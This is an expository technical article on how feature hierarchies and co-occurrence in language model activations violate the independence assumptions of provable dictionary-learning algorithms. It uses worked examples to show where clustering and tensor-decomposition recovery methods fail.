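# Co-occurring and hierarchical features in language models, and the independence assumptions of provable dictionary learning

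## Features, supports and the meaning of independence

Dictionary learning is the problem of recovering an unknown set of vectors from data in which every data point is a weighted sum of only a few of them. Bruno Olshausen and David Field formulated it in the 1990s, in work on how the visual cortex represents images, and engineers later applied it to tasks such as removing noise from photographs. Since about 2023, researchers have used it to study the internals of language models. These models internally represent each token (a word or a piece of one) as a long list of numbers, called its activation. Researchers hope that each activation is a sum of a few directions, each standing for one property of the text, such as "this token starts with S". Dictionary learning would then recover the directions.

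Certain algorithms provably recover the dictionary in polynomial time. The proofs assume that features switch on independently, or nearly so. Properties of text do not behave that way. For example, every occurrence of the word "short" starts with S, and no token starts with both S and T. How much this mismatch matters depends on exactly what the proofs assume, and "independence" often refers loosely to several assumptions that can fail separately.

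### The model y = Ax

Each sample is an activation y, a list of n numbers. The standard model of the data is y = Ax, where the dictionary A is an n × m matrix. Each column of A is a feature, a unit vector in activation space that the language model is hypothesized to use for one property of its input. Each entry of x is a coefficient that gives the strength of one feature in the sample, and most coefficients are zero. The support of a sample is the set of features with non-zero coefficients, and k is the maximum support size.

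*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a sentence that mentions a muddy footprint and a broken window, after which the model should predict "burglary". The activation just before that word would be a sum of a "muddy footprint" direction and a "broken window" direction, each with its own coefficient. Suppose, for simplicity, that activations have only two dimensions, and that "muddy footprint" is the direction (1, 0), "broken window" is (0, 1), and an unrelated feature, "cake recipe", is (0.6, 0.8). Then coefficients of 3 and 4 on the first two features produce the activation (3, 4), and so does a coefficient of 5 on "cake recipe" alone.

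Some ambiguity of this kind is unavoidable when the dictionary has more columns than rows, because the columns are then linearly dependent. This is the case of interest because language models appear to represent more properties than they have dimensions, which is called superposition. A preference for small supports usually identifies the right explanation, though in the toy case it would select the cake. Real activations have many more dimensions than the toy case. Chen and colleagues put the usual number in current models between about 1,000 and 4,000. In spaces that large, a great many directions can be nearly perpendicular to one another, so a few of them rarely add up to a multiple of another.

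In dictionary learning, both A and x are unknown. Even a perfect method can recover the columns of A only in an arbitrary order and, if coefficients can be negative, with arbitrary signs.

The usual tool for language models is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to reconstruct activations from a few active units. An encoder computes f = ReLU(W_enc·y + b_enc), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and a decoder computes the reconstruction W_dec·f + b_dec. Training reduces the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty on the size of f; some variants drop the penalty and keep only the largest few entries of f. Each unit is called a latent, and its decoder column is a possibly poor estimate of some feature. Most of the recovery proofs concern quite different algorithms. Chen and colleagues present what they believe to be the first SAE training method with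 a recovery proof, which applies to data drawn from a statistical model of their own.

Because of the ReLU, SAE coefficients are usually non-negative. Chen and colleagues apply the same restriction to the features themselves, because the opposite of a feature's direction would often stand for a different or even contradictory concept. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), a benchmark of artificial activations, follows this convention by drawing each active coefficient from a bell curve and setting negative draws to zero. Many of the proofs, however, assume coefficients that are positive and negative in equal measure.

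### Why a proof must assume something about supports

No method can recover a feature that appears in almost none of the samples, as Awasthi and Vijayaraghavan (2018) point out in *Towards Learning Sparsely Used Dictionaries with Arbitrary Supports*. Every proof therefore has to assume that each feature occurs often enough.

Even features that appear often can be impossible to identify if they always appear together. Barak, Kelner and Steurer (2014), in *Dictionary Learning and Tensor Decomposition via the Sum-of-Squares Method*, consider two such features with coefficients drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. If the two directions are perpendicular, their weighted sum forms a round cloud of points in the plane they span. Rotating both directions by the same angle within that plane leaves the cloud unchanged. The samples therefore contain no information about which perpendicular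 pair is the true one, so more data or computing time would not help. If the two features instead always appear with strength 1, the data contain only their sum, and any way of splitting it into two parts fits.

Language falls somewhere between perfect co-occurrence and the opposite extreme, the independent-support model, in which each feature is on with its own probability, independently of the others.

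### Hierarchy and exclusion

Three patterns of dependence recur in work on language models. One is strict hierarchy, in which a child feature never fires without its parent. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) uses "short" as the child and "starts with S" as the parent. Hierarchies can have more than two levels, as with "golden retriever", "dog" and "animal", an example from Chanin and Garriga-Alonso. Their benchmark enforces the hierarchy by setting a child's coefficient to zero whenever its parent is off.

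In a soft hierarchy, the child feature occasionally fires without its parent. For example, a feature for the word "penicillin" might almost always fire in text that also activates a "medical writing" feature, but occasionally fire in a war novel that doesn't. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues built an artificial version in which the child appears with its parent 95% of the time and alone the other 5%.

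Two features are mutually exclusive if they never fire together. First letters are the clearest example, since a token that starts with S cannot start with T. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of "dog" and "bird", since no single animal is both. The corresponding features may not exclude each other in an activation, however, because an activation can carry information about a whole sentence, and a sentence can mention both animals.

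The running example is a pair of features from Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues. The parent fires in 25% of activations, and the child fires in 5%, only when the parent does. Out of 1,000 activations, 50 contain both features, 200 contain only the parent, and 750 contain neither. If the two features were independent, only 12.5 would contain both.

### Four measures of co-occurrence

If a parent feature fires at rate p, its child at rate q, and both together at rate r, then independence means r = p·q. Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom used this product in a LessWrong post as the baseline for judging how often SAE latents fire together. Lift is r divided by p·q. Cosine overlap is r divided by the square root of p·q, and it compares the features' firing patterns, not the angle between their directions. The phi coefficient is the ordinary correlation between two on–off variables. Jaccard overlap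 is the number of activations with both features divided by the number with at least one.

| Measure | Definition | Value in a strict hierarchy | Rates 0.25 and 0.05 | Rates 0.01 and 0.002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | r / (p·q) | 1/p | 4 | 100 |
| Cosine overlap | r / √(p·q) | √(q/p) | 0.447 | 0.447 |
| Phi coefficient | (r − p·q) / √(p(1−p)·q(1−q)) | √(q(1−p) / (p(1−q))) | 0.397 | 0.445 |
| Jaccard overlap | r / (p + q − r) | q/p | 0.2 | 0.2 |

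In a strict hierarchy the joint rate r equals the child's rate q, and substituting r = q gives the general formulas. Lift becomes q/(p·q) = 1/p, so it does not depend on the child's rate. When the child fires, the parent is certain to fire. That is four times the parent's usual probability if the parent fires in a quarter of activations, and a hundred times if it fires in one of a hundred. Cosine overlap and Jaccard overlap depend only on the ratio of the two rates, which is one to five in both columns.

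So the same kind of relation can look moderate or enormous depending on the measure. Cosine overlap gives a common parent and a rare one the same score, whereas several of the recovery proofs make assumptions that amount to limits on lift. A reader can't determine from a cosine overlap of 0.447 alone whether such a limit holds.

These measures change little if the hierarchy has occasional exceptions. If the child still fires 5% of the time, but the parent fires with it in only 95% of those cases, lift falls from 4 to 3.8, cosine overlap to 0.425, phi to 0.371 and Jaccard overlap to 0.188.

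Mutual exclusion is harder to detect. Lift, cosine overlap and Jaccard overlap are all zero, and phi is negative, but for rare features most of these values are nearly the same as under independence. For two features with firing rates of 0.01 and 0.002, phi is about −0.0045 if they are mutually exclusive and 0 if they are independent. Cosine overlap is 0 if they are mutually exclusive and about 0.0045 if they are independent. Lift differs more clearly (0 against 1), but measuring the difference takes enough data. Independence predicts 20 joint firings in a million tokens but only one in 50,000, so a count of zero in the smaller sample is weak evidence of mutual exclusion.

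Researchers choose among the measures for practical reasons. Clarke and colleagues found that a small subset of latents fires on very many tokens, so they normalised by Jaccard overlap to make comparisons fairer. In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024) tried several measures and found that phi gave the closest match between latents that fire together and latents whose directions are close. They also counted two latents as co-occurring if both fired anywhere within the same block of 256 tokens, while Clarke and colleagues required both to fire on the same token. The recovery proofs concern single samples, which for language models are normally the activations at single tokens. Two latents could fire in many of the same blocks, for instance because both relate to computer code, but never on the same token.

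All four measures compare features in pairs, and dependence among larger groups can be much stronger. Suppose "animal" fires in 25% of activations, "dog" in 5% and "golden retriever" in 1%, and each of the last two fires only when the one before it does. The lift is 4 for "animal" with either of the other features, and 20 for "dog" with "golden retriever". All three fire together in 1% of activations, which is 80 times the 0.0125% expected under independence.

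### Four assumptions that often travel together

Independence of supports is the strongest of the usual assumptions about which features fire. Under it, every pair and every larger group of features has a lift of 1. The running example violates this assumption, as does any hierarchy or exclusion, however mild.

The bounded-moment condition is weaker than independence. *New Algorithms for Learning Incoherent and Overcomplete Dictionaries* (Arora, Ge and Moitra, 2014) requires only that small groups of features fire together at most a constant factor more often than they would under independence, where the constant does not grow with the size of the dictionary. For example, if a rule switches on exactly 2 of 10 features at random, each feature fires with probability 0.2 and a given pair fires together with probability 1/45. Under independence the pair would fire together with probability 0.04,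 so the lift, which is the ratio of the two, is about 0.56. The condition therefore holds even though the features are dependent. It also allows mutually exclusive features, whose lift is zero, because it sets only an upper limit.

Hierarchies can violate the condition. In a strict hierarchy, the lift of a parent–child pair is one over the parent's firing rate. In the main setting of Arora and colleagues, each of the m features fires at a rate of roughly k/m, so this lift is roughly m/k, which grows without limit as the dictionary gets larger while supports stay small. Pairwise lifts would stay bounded if parents stayed common. A parent that fires 25% of the time, for example, gives a lift of 4, which is allowed if the permitted constant is 10. But such a hierarchy would depart from the assumption that all features fire at similar rates.

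Sign symmetry concerns the values of the coefficients, given the support. Arora and colleagues assume in their main result that non-zero coefficients average zero and are independent of one another; they also prove a weaker result without assuming a zero average. Random signs help because products of different coefficients cancel on average, even when the features often fire together. Non-negative coefficients violate sign symmetry whether or not any two features co-occur.

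Barak and colleagues note that subtracting one sample from another gives y − y′ = A(x − x′), a new sample from the same dictionary in which each coefficient, taken alone, is symmetric around zero. This fully restores sign symmetry if the original coefficients are independent, but not if the features form a hierarchy. If each feature in the running example has strength 1 whenever it fires, the average product of the two coefficients after the subtraction is 2 × (0.05 − 0.0125) = 0.075, but the theorem of Barak and colleagues needs such products to average zero. Non-negative coefficients are therefore a more serious problem when supports are dependent.

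Incoherence is a property of the dictionary alone. Arora and colleagues require the inner product of any two columns to be at most μ/√n, with μ growing no faster than log n, which makes the features nearly perpendicular when n is large. A randomly chosen dictionary satisfies this with high probability. In the benchmark of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, which has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, the average feature has a cosine similarity of about 0.15 with its closest neighbour. Incoherence does not restrict which features fire together. In the running example, the parent and child fire together although their directions are exactly perpendicular. Barak and colleagues prove approximate recovery without assuming incoherence, relying instead on their conditions on averages of products of coefficients.

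### What a violated assumption implies

A recovery guarantee is a theorem that, if certain conditions hold, a particular algorithm finds the dictionary within a stated number of samples and running time. The conditions are sufficient but may not be necessary, so the algorithm may still work when they fail. Showing that it breaks down requires either a proof or a test on data that violates the conditions. Even if it does break down, another algorithm may succeed on the same samples.

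Only a failure of identifiability rules out every method. A dictionary is identifiable if it is the only one, up to order and sign, that fits the data under the stated assumptions. The perfectly paired features of Barak and colleagues are not identifiable. A recovery guarantee implies identifiability in the setting it covers, because no algorithm can reliably find the true dictionary if another fits the samples equally well. Identifiability does not by itself provide an efficient algorithm, however. Awasthi and Vijayaraghavan prove that the samples determine the dictionary for certain supports, but they use a search over a fine grid of candidate directions that may take exponential time.

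The running example shows why the "stated assumptions" matter in that definition. With all coefficients equal to 1, the two features contribute either the parent direction alone or the sum of parent and child. A dictionary of the parent direction and that sum, rescaled to length 1, also fits every such sample, and it never needs more than one active column, while the true dictionary sometimes needs two. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues call it absorption when an SAE learns this alternative. A rule that selects the sparsest explanation would choose the wrong dictionary. But the alternative's two columns have an inner product of about 0.71, so a method that requires nearly perpendicular columns could reject it and might still recover the true features.

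Awasthi and Vijayaraghavan wrote in 2018 that nobody knew whether the strong assumptions in existing proofs were necessary, even with unlimited computing time. They then gave a polynomial-time algorithm for data in which a small fraction of the samples have random supports and an adversary chooses the supports of the rest, so the supports as a whole can be far from independent.

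## Proofs that cluster samples by shared features

Awasthi and Vijayaraghavan credit two research groups, working independently, with the first polynomial-time recovery proofs for dictionaries that have more columns than rows. Knowing either the dictionary or each sample's coefficients would be enough to work out the other, but both are unknown at the start. Popular heuristics such as K-SVD guess one, solve for the other and repeat. This often works, but a poor first guess can lead to a wrong dictionary. The algorithms in the two proofs instead start by finding sets of samples that share a feature, which doesn't require knowing the feature's direction.

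### From inner products to clusters

The algorithm of Arora and colleagues takes the inner product of each pair of activations and joins the two samples by an edge in a graph if the result is above 1/2 or below −1/2. The inner product of y = Ax and y′ = Ax′ is a sum of terms x_i·x′_j·⟨A_i, A_j⟩, one for each feature i active in the first sample and each feature j active in the second. If all non-zero coefficients are 1 or −1, a shared feature contributes 1 or −1, because every column has length 1. The remaining terms involve two different columns, and incoherence limits the size of each to μ/√n.

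These remaining terms are small, but there can be k² of them. For example, suppose n = 2,304 (so √n = 48) and μ = 1. Two samples with ten active features each, none of them shared, have 100 such terms of up to 1/48. If all the terms had the same sign, they could add up to 2.1 and create a false edge. With random signs, most of the sum cancels, and its typical size is at most 10/48, or about 0.21. Because of this cancellation, the graph has no false edges for k up to the order of √n/(μ log n) with sign symmetry, but only up to the order of n^(1/4)/√μ without it. Neither bound requires any assumption about which features are active together.

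An edge shows that two samples share a feature, but not which one. One sample could share "muddy footprint" with a second and "broken window" with a third. To check whether three samples all share one feature, the algorithm counts their common neighbours, the samples with an edge to each of the three. If the three share a feature, a random further sample is a common neighbour with probability at least k/(2m), mostly because it may contain the same feature. If they don't, the further sample has to share different features with them. When features fire almost independently, this has probability at most k⁶/m³ plus a term of order k³/m², which is far below k/m as long as k is well below m^(2/5). The algorithm sets the threshold for its count at k/(10m) of all samples, about a tenth of the size of a typical cluster.

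The algorithm then picks a random edge, between samples u and v, and collects every sample w for which u, v and w pass the test. If u and v share exactly one feature, the collection consists of the samples that contain this feature. Arora and colleagues call u and v an identifying pair for the feature. If u and v share two features, the collection includes the samples that contain either one. The algorithm later deletes this collection, because an identifying pair for one of the two features produces a smaller set that also contains u and v. After roughly m·log²m random edges, the algorithm has very probably found an identifying pair for every feature.

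The last step estimates one dictionary column from each cluster. The algorithm averages the matrices yyᵀ over the samples in the cluster and takes the top singular vector, which is the direction along which the samples have the largest mean square. Every sample in the cluster has a component of full strength along the shared feature, so the mean square in that direction is at least 1. Any other feature appears in only a few samples, and the mean square in directions perpendicular to the shared feature is at most about k/m + μk/√n. The estimate's error is on the order of the larger of μk/√n and √(k/m), and more samples do not reduce it.

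When the coefficients have random signs, the algorithm can get a better estimate by sorting a cluster by the sign of the shared feature's coefficient and averaging only the samples with the same sign. The other features then cancel out, and the error shrinks as the number of samples grows. For data without noise, Arora and colleagues add a refinement that reduces the error by a constant factor in each round.

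For 16,384 features with six active at a time, the theorem's formula gives about 72 million samples, ignoring constants, and the algorithm compares every pair of them. Arora and colleagues concede that this may be too slow for large problems, and suggest using faster versions of the clustering to find a good starting point for K-SVD.

### Two sets of assumptions

Arora and colleagues prove their main result, Theorem 1.4, for a class of distributions they call Γ. They also sketch a proof of Theorem 1.6, which covers a class D that allows more dependence but requires smaller supports. In both classes, each feature fires at a rate within a constant factor of k/m.

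| | Class Γ with bounded ℓ-wise moments | Class D |
|---|---|---|
| Size of non-zero coefficients | Between 1 and a constant C, positive or negative | The same |
| Average of non-zero coefficients | Zero | Anything |
| Dependence among coefficient values | Independent, given which features are active | Allowed |
| Joint firing | Any ℓ features fire together at most c^ℓ times as often as under independence, with c constant | Pairs at most n^ε times as often; triples at most a factor that grows more slowly than n^(1/4) |
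| Largest support, up to a constant | Smaller of m^((ℓ−1)/(2ℓ−1)) and √n/(μ log n) | Smaller of m^(1/4) and n^(1/4−ε/2)/√μ |
| Error of the recovered columns | As small as desired, with enough samples | Of the order of k√μ/n^(1/4−ε/2) |

For ℓ = 3, the first limit on the support in class Γ is m^(2/5), which comes from the triple test. Larger values of ℓ correspond to tests on larger groups of samples and bring the exponent closer to 1/2, but they increase the running time and require a condition on how larger groups of features fire together.

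Both classes allow more dependence among features than independent component analysis, an older technique whose recovery proofs require every three features to be exactly independent, or every four if the dictionary has more columns than rows. Arora and colleagues need only upper limits on dependence, because sparsity partly replaces independence in their proofs.

If language models' features have non-negative coefficients, class D is more relevant to them than class Γ, which does not allow such coefficients. The zero average may also matter outside the proofs. Arora and colleagues report that K-SVD performed worse in their experiments when the coefficients did not average zero, but they mention this in a single sentence and give no figures.

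### How much co-occurrence class D allows

In class D, the permitted support shrinks as the permitted lift rises, which limits how much co-occurrence the class can accommodate even though n^ε grows with the dimension. Ignoring constants and incoherence, the limit is k ≤ n^(1/4)/√L, where L is the largest lift of any pair.

Chen and colleagues give a range of 1,000 to 4,000 activation dimensions for current models. For n = 2,304, which is within that range, the fourth root is about 6.9. If the largest lift is 4, the limit on k is about 3.5, so an activation could not have four active features, such as a muddy footprint, a broken window and two properties of the current token. If the largest lift is 100, the limit is about 0.7, so not even one feature could be active.

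These figures illustrate an asymptotic bound and are not thresholds for any real model. The theorem does not specify the constants, which could make the figures much higher or lower. The same rough calculation gives a limit of 6.2 for class Γ, slightly below the 6.9 for class D without any excess co-occurrence, although class D is more restrictive when n is large.

The assumption about firing rates restricts hierarchies even more than the limit on lift does. With 16,384 features, three active at a time and a lift of at most 4, a parent can be active in only about 0.07% of the samples that contain its child, while in a strict hierarchy it is active in all of them. At these firing rates, a strict hierarchy has a lift of about m/k, which is not bounded by any constant, so class Γ excludes it. Class D excludes it too, because with L = m/k the limit on the support becomes k ≤ √n/m, which is below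 1 for any dictionary with more columns than rows.

When the parent is common, as in the running example, the lift is low, but the parent fires far more often than k/m in a large sparse dictionary. Neither theorem covers this case, and the algorithm misses the child.

### Why the child's cluster never appears

In the running example, 1,000 activations include 200 with only the parent and 50 with both parent and child. If the two directions are perpendicular, all coefficients equal 1, and other features are ignored, two samples that contain the parent have an inner product of 2 when both also contain the child, and 1 otherwise. Both values exceed 1/2, so all 250 samples have edges to one another. The graph would be the same if the child did not exist, so the child's 50 samples cannot be distinguished from the rest of the parent's cluster.

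The inner products contain enough information to find the child. If the algorithm required an inner product above 1.5, only samples with the child would have edges to one another, and they would form a separate cluster. In this simple case, then, the algorithm misses the child because of its choice of threshold. With many features of varying strength, no single threshold would separate all the cases this cleanly.

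With random signs, two samples that contain both features have an inner product of 2, 0 or −2, and half of such pairs lose their edge because the contributions of parent and child cancel. This doesn't change the result, because the 200 parent-only samples still have edges to every sample that contains the parent. Any three samples with the parent therefore have about 200 common neighbours. That is well above the threshold of a tenth of a typical cluster, which is 25 if based on the parent's cluster and 5 if based on the child's. Even if the algorithm starts from two samples that both contain the child, it collects all 250 samples with the parent.

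The proof fails for a strict child feature because no amount of data contains an identifying pair for it, meaning two samples that have only that feature in common. Any two samples that share the child also share its parent. The parent does have identifying pairs, since two samples that contain it usually don't both contain the child.

A few exceptions to the hierarchy would supply identifying pairs for the child, but the algorithm would still get the child's cluster wrong. Out of 2,000 activations in the soft version of the example, 100 contain the child, and 95 of these also contain the parent. Let u and v be two of the five samples that contain the child without the parent, and let w contain only the parent. No feature is common to all three. With positive coefficients, each of the 95 samples with both features has an edge to u and v through the child and to w through the parent, so u,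 v and w have 95 common neighbours. This is almost as many as the 100 or so that u and v have with a third sample containing the child. The threshold, between 10 and 50, is below both counts, so the algorithm adds w and all other parent-only samples to the child's cluster. The proof excludes such false matches by assuming that a sample rarely connects to the three through different features, but 95% of the samples with the child do so here.

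Arora and colleagues note that their clustering argument tolerates significant positive correlation among features. It works whenever two samples are much less likely to share two or more features than to share exactly one, by a factor of about k. In the strict version of the running example, two random samples share only the parent with a probability of 6%, and both features with a probability of 0.25%. Sharing both is 24 times rarer, which would satisfy the condition for small k. But this average over all features can hide a failure for the child, because recovering it requires pairs of samples that share only the child, and there are none.

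### The direction that the child's cluster would give

Even if the algorithm were given the correct cluster, the 50 samples that contain the child, it would struggle to find the child's direction. The last step looks for the direction with the largest mean square, and any candidate in the plane of the two features has the form a·parent + b·child with a² + b² = 1.

If both coefficients are always 1, every sample has a component of a + b along the candidate direction, so the mean square is (a + b)². This is 1 along the true child, where a = 0 and b = 1, but its maximum is 2, at a = b = 1/√2. The top singular vector is then the sum of parent and child, rescaled to length 1, and its cosine with each of them is 1/√2, or about 0.71. Other active features shift this direction slightly. The top direction is also the same if the two strengths vary independently with the same positive mean and the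 same variance. If the child is always twice as strong as the parent, the cosine with the child rises to 0.89.

With random signs, the component along the candidate direction is a + b or a − b, up to an overall sign, with equal probability. The mean square is then a² + b² = 1 in every direction in the plane, including the parent's and the child's, so the top singular vector depends on chance fluctuations in the sample. The proof relies on a gap between the largest and second-largest singular values, and here the gap is zero. If the two features differ in typical strength, the top singular vector aligns with the stronger one, and class Γ does not guarantee that this is the child.

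The alternative, sorting the samples by sign, fails for another reason. The algorithm compares signs using pairs of samples that appear together in only one cluster, but every pair in the child's cluster also appears in the parent's. If the sorting could succeed, it would give the right answer, because the parent's signs cancel out among samples with a positive child coefficient. Methods that use more than mean squares, such as independent component analysis, are also an option. In the plane of the two features, the samples lie at the corners of a square whose sides are parallel to the features, and these methods can find the directions of the sides.

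The estimate of the parent is much better. In the parent's own cluster of 250 samples, with random signs, the mean square is 1 along the parent's direction and only 0.2 along the child's. With coefficients of 1, the mean square is 0.8a² + 0.2(a + b)², and the direction that maximizes it has a cosine of 0.97 with the true parent, which is a tilt of about 13 degrees towards the child.

For class D, the error bound is too loose at realistic sizes to rule out a merged direction. A unit vector with a cosine of 0.71 to the child is at a distance of 0.77 from it. For n = 2,304, a lift of 4 and three active features, the bound is about 0.87, again ignoring constants and incoherence. As n grows with the other quantities fixed, the bound falls below 0.77 and rules out such a vector.

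### Searching for cliques

Agarwal, Anandkumar and Netrapalli (2013) build a similar graph in *A Clustering Approach to Learn Sparsely-Used Overcomplete Dictionaries*. They need fewer samples, roughly in proportion to m instead of m², but make stronger assumptions about the supports. They assume that each sample contains exactly k features, chosen uniformly at random, and that non-zero coefficients average zero. For approximate recovery, k can grow no faster than the fourth root of n or m, whichever is smaller.

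For each edge of the graph, their algorithm treats the two connected samples as anchors. It collects all the anchors' common neighbours, divides them into pairs, and checks how many pairs have an edge. If the anchors share exactly one feature, nearly all their common neighbours contain it too and so form a clique, a group of samples that all have edges to one another. If the anchors share two features, some common neighbours contain one of the features and some the other. Agarwal and colleagues prove that at least one in sixteen pairs then lacks an edge, compared with at most a fraction 24k³/m of pairs when the anchors share exactly one feature. The algorithm accepts the anchors if more than 61/64 of the pairs have an edge, and then takes the top singular vector of the common neighbours.

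In a strict hierarchy with positive coefficients, the test accepts anchors that it should reject. Two anchors that contain both parent and child share two features, but their common neighbours are the samples that contain the parent, which all have edges to one another. The algorithm then produces another copy of the slightly tilted parent and discards it as a duplicate, so it never produces a column for the child.

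Agarwal and colleagues suggest, without proof, that their analysis could extend to non-random supports that satisfy an "expansion" condition. Their argument needs a large set of samples for each feature, in which any two samples share only that feature. A strict child has no such set, so this extension would probably not cover it.

### Weighting samples by their similarity to a pair

Arora, Ge and colleagues (2015) do not use the graph in *Simple, Efficient, and Neural Algorithms for Sparse Coding*. Their method picks two samples u and v and gives every other sample y the weight ⟨y, u⟩·⟨y, v⟩, which tends to be large if y shares a feature with both. It then computes the weighted average of yyᵀ. If u and v share exactly one feature, this matrix has one dominant singular vector, close to the feature's direction. The method keeps the vector if the largest singular value is big enough and the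 next one is small enough. A simple iterative procedure then improves these initial estimates. Up to logarithmic factors, mk samples are enough, and k can be as large as the order of √n/(μ log n).

The support condition is that each feature fires at a rate of order k/m and each pair at a rate of order k²/m². Given the support, coefficients average zero and are pairwise independent. The condition on pairs limits the joint rate from below and above, so read literally it excludes mutually exclusive features as well as hierarchies. However, the error bounds for both stages use only the upper limit, so mutually exclusive features do not weaken them. Arora and colleagues defend the model by arguing that sparse coding was originally meant to find representations with almost independent coordinates.

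The joint rates enter the weighted average as error terms. Joint rates of order k²/m² are much smaller than the useful term, which is of order k/m. But for a strict child and its parent, the joint rate is the child's own rate, so the error is as large as the child's contribution. In the running example with random signs, even two samples that both contain the child do not produce its direction. In half the cases, the top singular vector is exactly the parent. In the other half, it lies 22.5 degrees from the parent and 67.5 degrees from the child. Pairs in which at least one sample contains only the parent give vectors even closer to the parent.

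Awasthi and Vijayaraghavan use this method to illustrate a weakness it shares with many others. It depends on averages over all samples, and samples with unhelpful supports can so outnumber the helpful ones that the helpful ones barely affect the average. In a soft hierarchy, this could happen to the few samples that contain the child without its parent.

The iterative stage is much less sensitive to the hierarchy. It estimates which features are active in each sample by comparing the sample with the current columns. The proof that this estimate is correct relies only on the random signs, so it holds for any given support. The procedure then adjusts the columns to reduce what they leave unexplained. Suppose the current estimate of the child tilts slightly towards the parent, by an amount e, and the estimate of the parent tilts towards the child by f. With a step size of 4, one over the parent's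 firing rate, one round on the running example changes e to 0.8e − 0.2f and f to −0.2e, ignoring higher-order terms. Both tilts shrink to zero over repeated rounds, and the slowest part of the error shrinks by about 15% per round. This is possible because the parent-only samples contain the parent's direction without the child's. For this pair of features, the method fails at finding a first estimate near the child, but it would converge to the right direction if it started from one.

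## Proofs that decompose tensors of moments

The clustering algorithms search for pairs of samples that share exactly one feature, but any two samples that share a strict child also share its parent. Barak and colleagues instead use averages over all samples to look for directions along which activations are usually close to zero but occasionally large. A feature's own direction behaves this way because its coefficient is zero in most samples.

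### From squares to fourth powers

Suppose two perpendicular features each fire in 1% of samples, independently, with a strength of 1 or −1 at random. A unit vector in their plane has components a and b along the two features, with a² + b² = 1. The mean square of the activations along this vector is 0.01a² + 0.01b², which equals 0.01 in every direction. Mean squares therefore give no information about the features' directions within the plane.

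The average fourth power is 0.01a⁴ + 0.01b⁴ + 0.0006a²b². It equals 0.01 along each feature and about 0.005 halfway between them, so it peaks along the features.

The fourth-order moment tensor is the array of averages of all products of four activation entries, and it determines the average fourth power in every direction. It is large: with 2,304 activation dimensions, it has about 28 trillion entries. If coefficients have random signs, the average fourth power along a unit vector u is

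Σ_i E[x_i⁴]·⟨A_i, u⟩⁴ + 3·Σ_{i≠j} E[x_i²x_j²]·⟨A_i, u⟩²·⟨A_j, u⟩²,

where E stands for the average over samples. The sum over i has one term per dictionary column, and decomposing the tensor means finding the columns from this sum. Ma, Shi and Steurer (2016), in *Polynomial-time tensor decompositions with sum-of-squares*, point out that such decompositions are often unique up to the order of the columns, whereas the factors of a matrix are unique only up to a rotation.

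The sum over pairs contains the cross terms, which come from features that fire in the same sample. If features are independent, E[x_i²x_j²] is the product of the two features' mean squares, which is small for rare features (1% of E[x_i⁴] in the example). With independence, subtracting three times the square of the mean square along u also removes the cross terms completely, leaving one term per column with weight E[x_i⁴] − 3(E[x_i²])².

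Independent component analysis (ICA) relies on this kind of cancellation. The remaining weight is zero for a normal distribution, so ICA needs coefficients that are not normally distributed. It also needs independence among groups larger than pairs, because an entry of a d-th order tensor can involve d different coefficients. Schramm and Steurer (2017) note in *Fast and robust tensor decomposition with applications to dictionary learning* that it is enough for every d coefficients to be independent. If the columns are linearly independent, a third-order tensor suffices, so the ICA proofs that Arora and colleagues cite need independence among only three features at a time, rather than four.

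Components estimated from real language data do not meet this requirement. *Understanding Higher-Order Correlations Among Semantic Components in Embeddings* (2024) applied ICA to word embeddings, which represent each word by a fixed list of 300 numbers. The components were uncorrelated, but the average product of two components' squares varied from pair to pair. If the components were independent and had unit variance, it would be 1 for every pair. For on–off features with fixed strengths and random signs, this average is the lift. The estimated components are therefore dependent, but they may be mixtures of the true features.

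### Recovery without independence

Barak and colleagues replace independence with two weaker conditions. They choose an even number d and scale the coefficients so that E[x_i^d] = 1 for every feature. The co-occurrence condition requires E[x_i^(d/2)·x_j^(d/2)] to be at most τ for every pair of features. The cancellation condition requires a product of up to d coefficients to average zero unless each coefficient appears an even number of times. For example, x_i·x_j and x_i³·x_j must average zero, but x_i²·x_j² need not. They call a distribution (d, τ)-nice if it satisfies both conditions.

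If d is large enough, their algorithm approximately recovers every column, in polynomial time when τ ≤ n^(−δ) for some fixed δ > 0. If τ is only a sufficiently small constant, the algorithm takes quasi-polynomial time, n^(O(log n)), which is slower than polynomial time but much faster than exponential time. The parameter τ roughly corresponds to the share of features active in a sample, so the number of active features can far exceed the limit of about √n in earlier proofs.

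The theorem restricts the largest eigenvalue σ of AᵀA instead of assuming incoherence. σ is at least m/n, and both d and the running time depend on it. Recovery is less accurate without incoherence. Each recovered vector has a squared cosine of at least 1 − ε with a true column, for a chosen ε, and Barak and colleagues note that exact recovery is impossible under such weak assumptions. The theorem can still rule out a merged parent–child direction where its conditions hold, because the sum of two perpendicular features has a squared cosine of only 0.5 with each.

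More data does not remove the cross terms, which can give the average d-th power many peaks far from any feature. An algorithm that climbs from a random starting direction could stop at one of these peaks. Barak and colleagues instead use the sum-of-squares method, a family of convex optimisation problems, to find a "pseudo-distribution" over directions with a high average d-th power. A pseudo-distribution behaves like a probability distribution in calculations with low-degree polynomials, but it cannot be sampled.

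The pseudo-distribution may be spread over all the columns, so the algorithm has to isolate one. It multiplies the weights by the squares of about log n random linear functions, which occasionally favour one column over all others. It then takes the top eigenvector of a weighted average. The running time is quasi-polynomial because the algorithm needs about log n functions.

For τ ≤ n^(−δ), the algorithm replaces the random functions with inner products with a few samples. If all these samples contain feature i, each one multiplies the weight of any other feature j, relative to i, by E[x_i²x_j²]/E[x_i⁴] on average. With equal fixed strengths, this factor is the probability that j is active when i is. If i is a strict child and j is its parent, the factor is 1, so more samples containing the child do not suppress the parent. If i is the parent and j is the child, the factor is 0.2 in the running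 example, so the child's relative weight shrinks quickly.

### Faster algorithms under the same conditions

Ma and colleagues reduced the running time from quasi-polynomial to polynomial when τ, σ, and the accuracy are all constant. Their algorithm constrains the pseudo-distribution to stay evenly spread instead of concentrating it on one column. It then applies a single random weight and takes the top eigenvector of the resulting matrix. The even spread prevents an arbitrary error direction from dominating. They use the same niceness conditions, so their improvement does not extend to more strongly dependent features.

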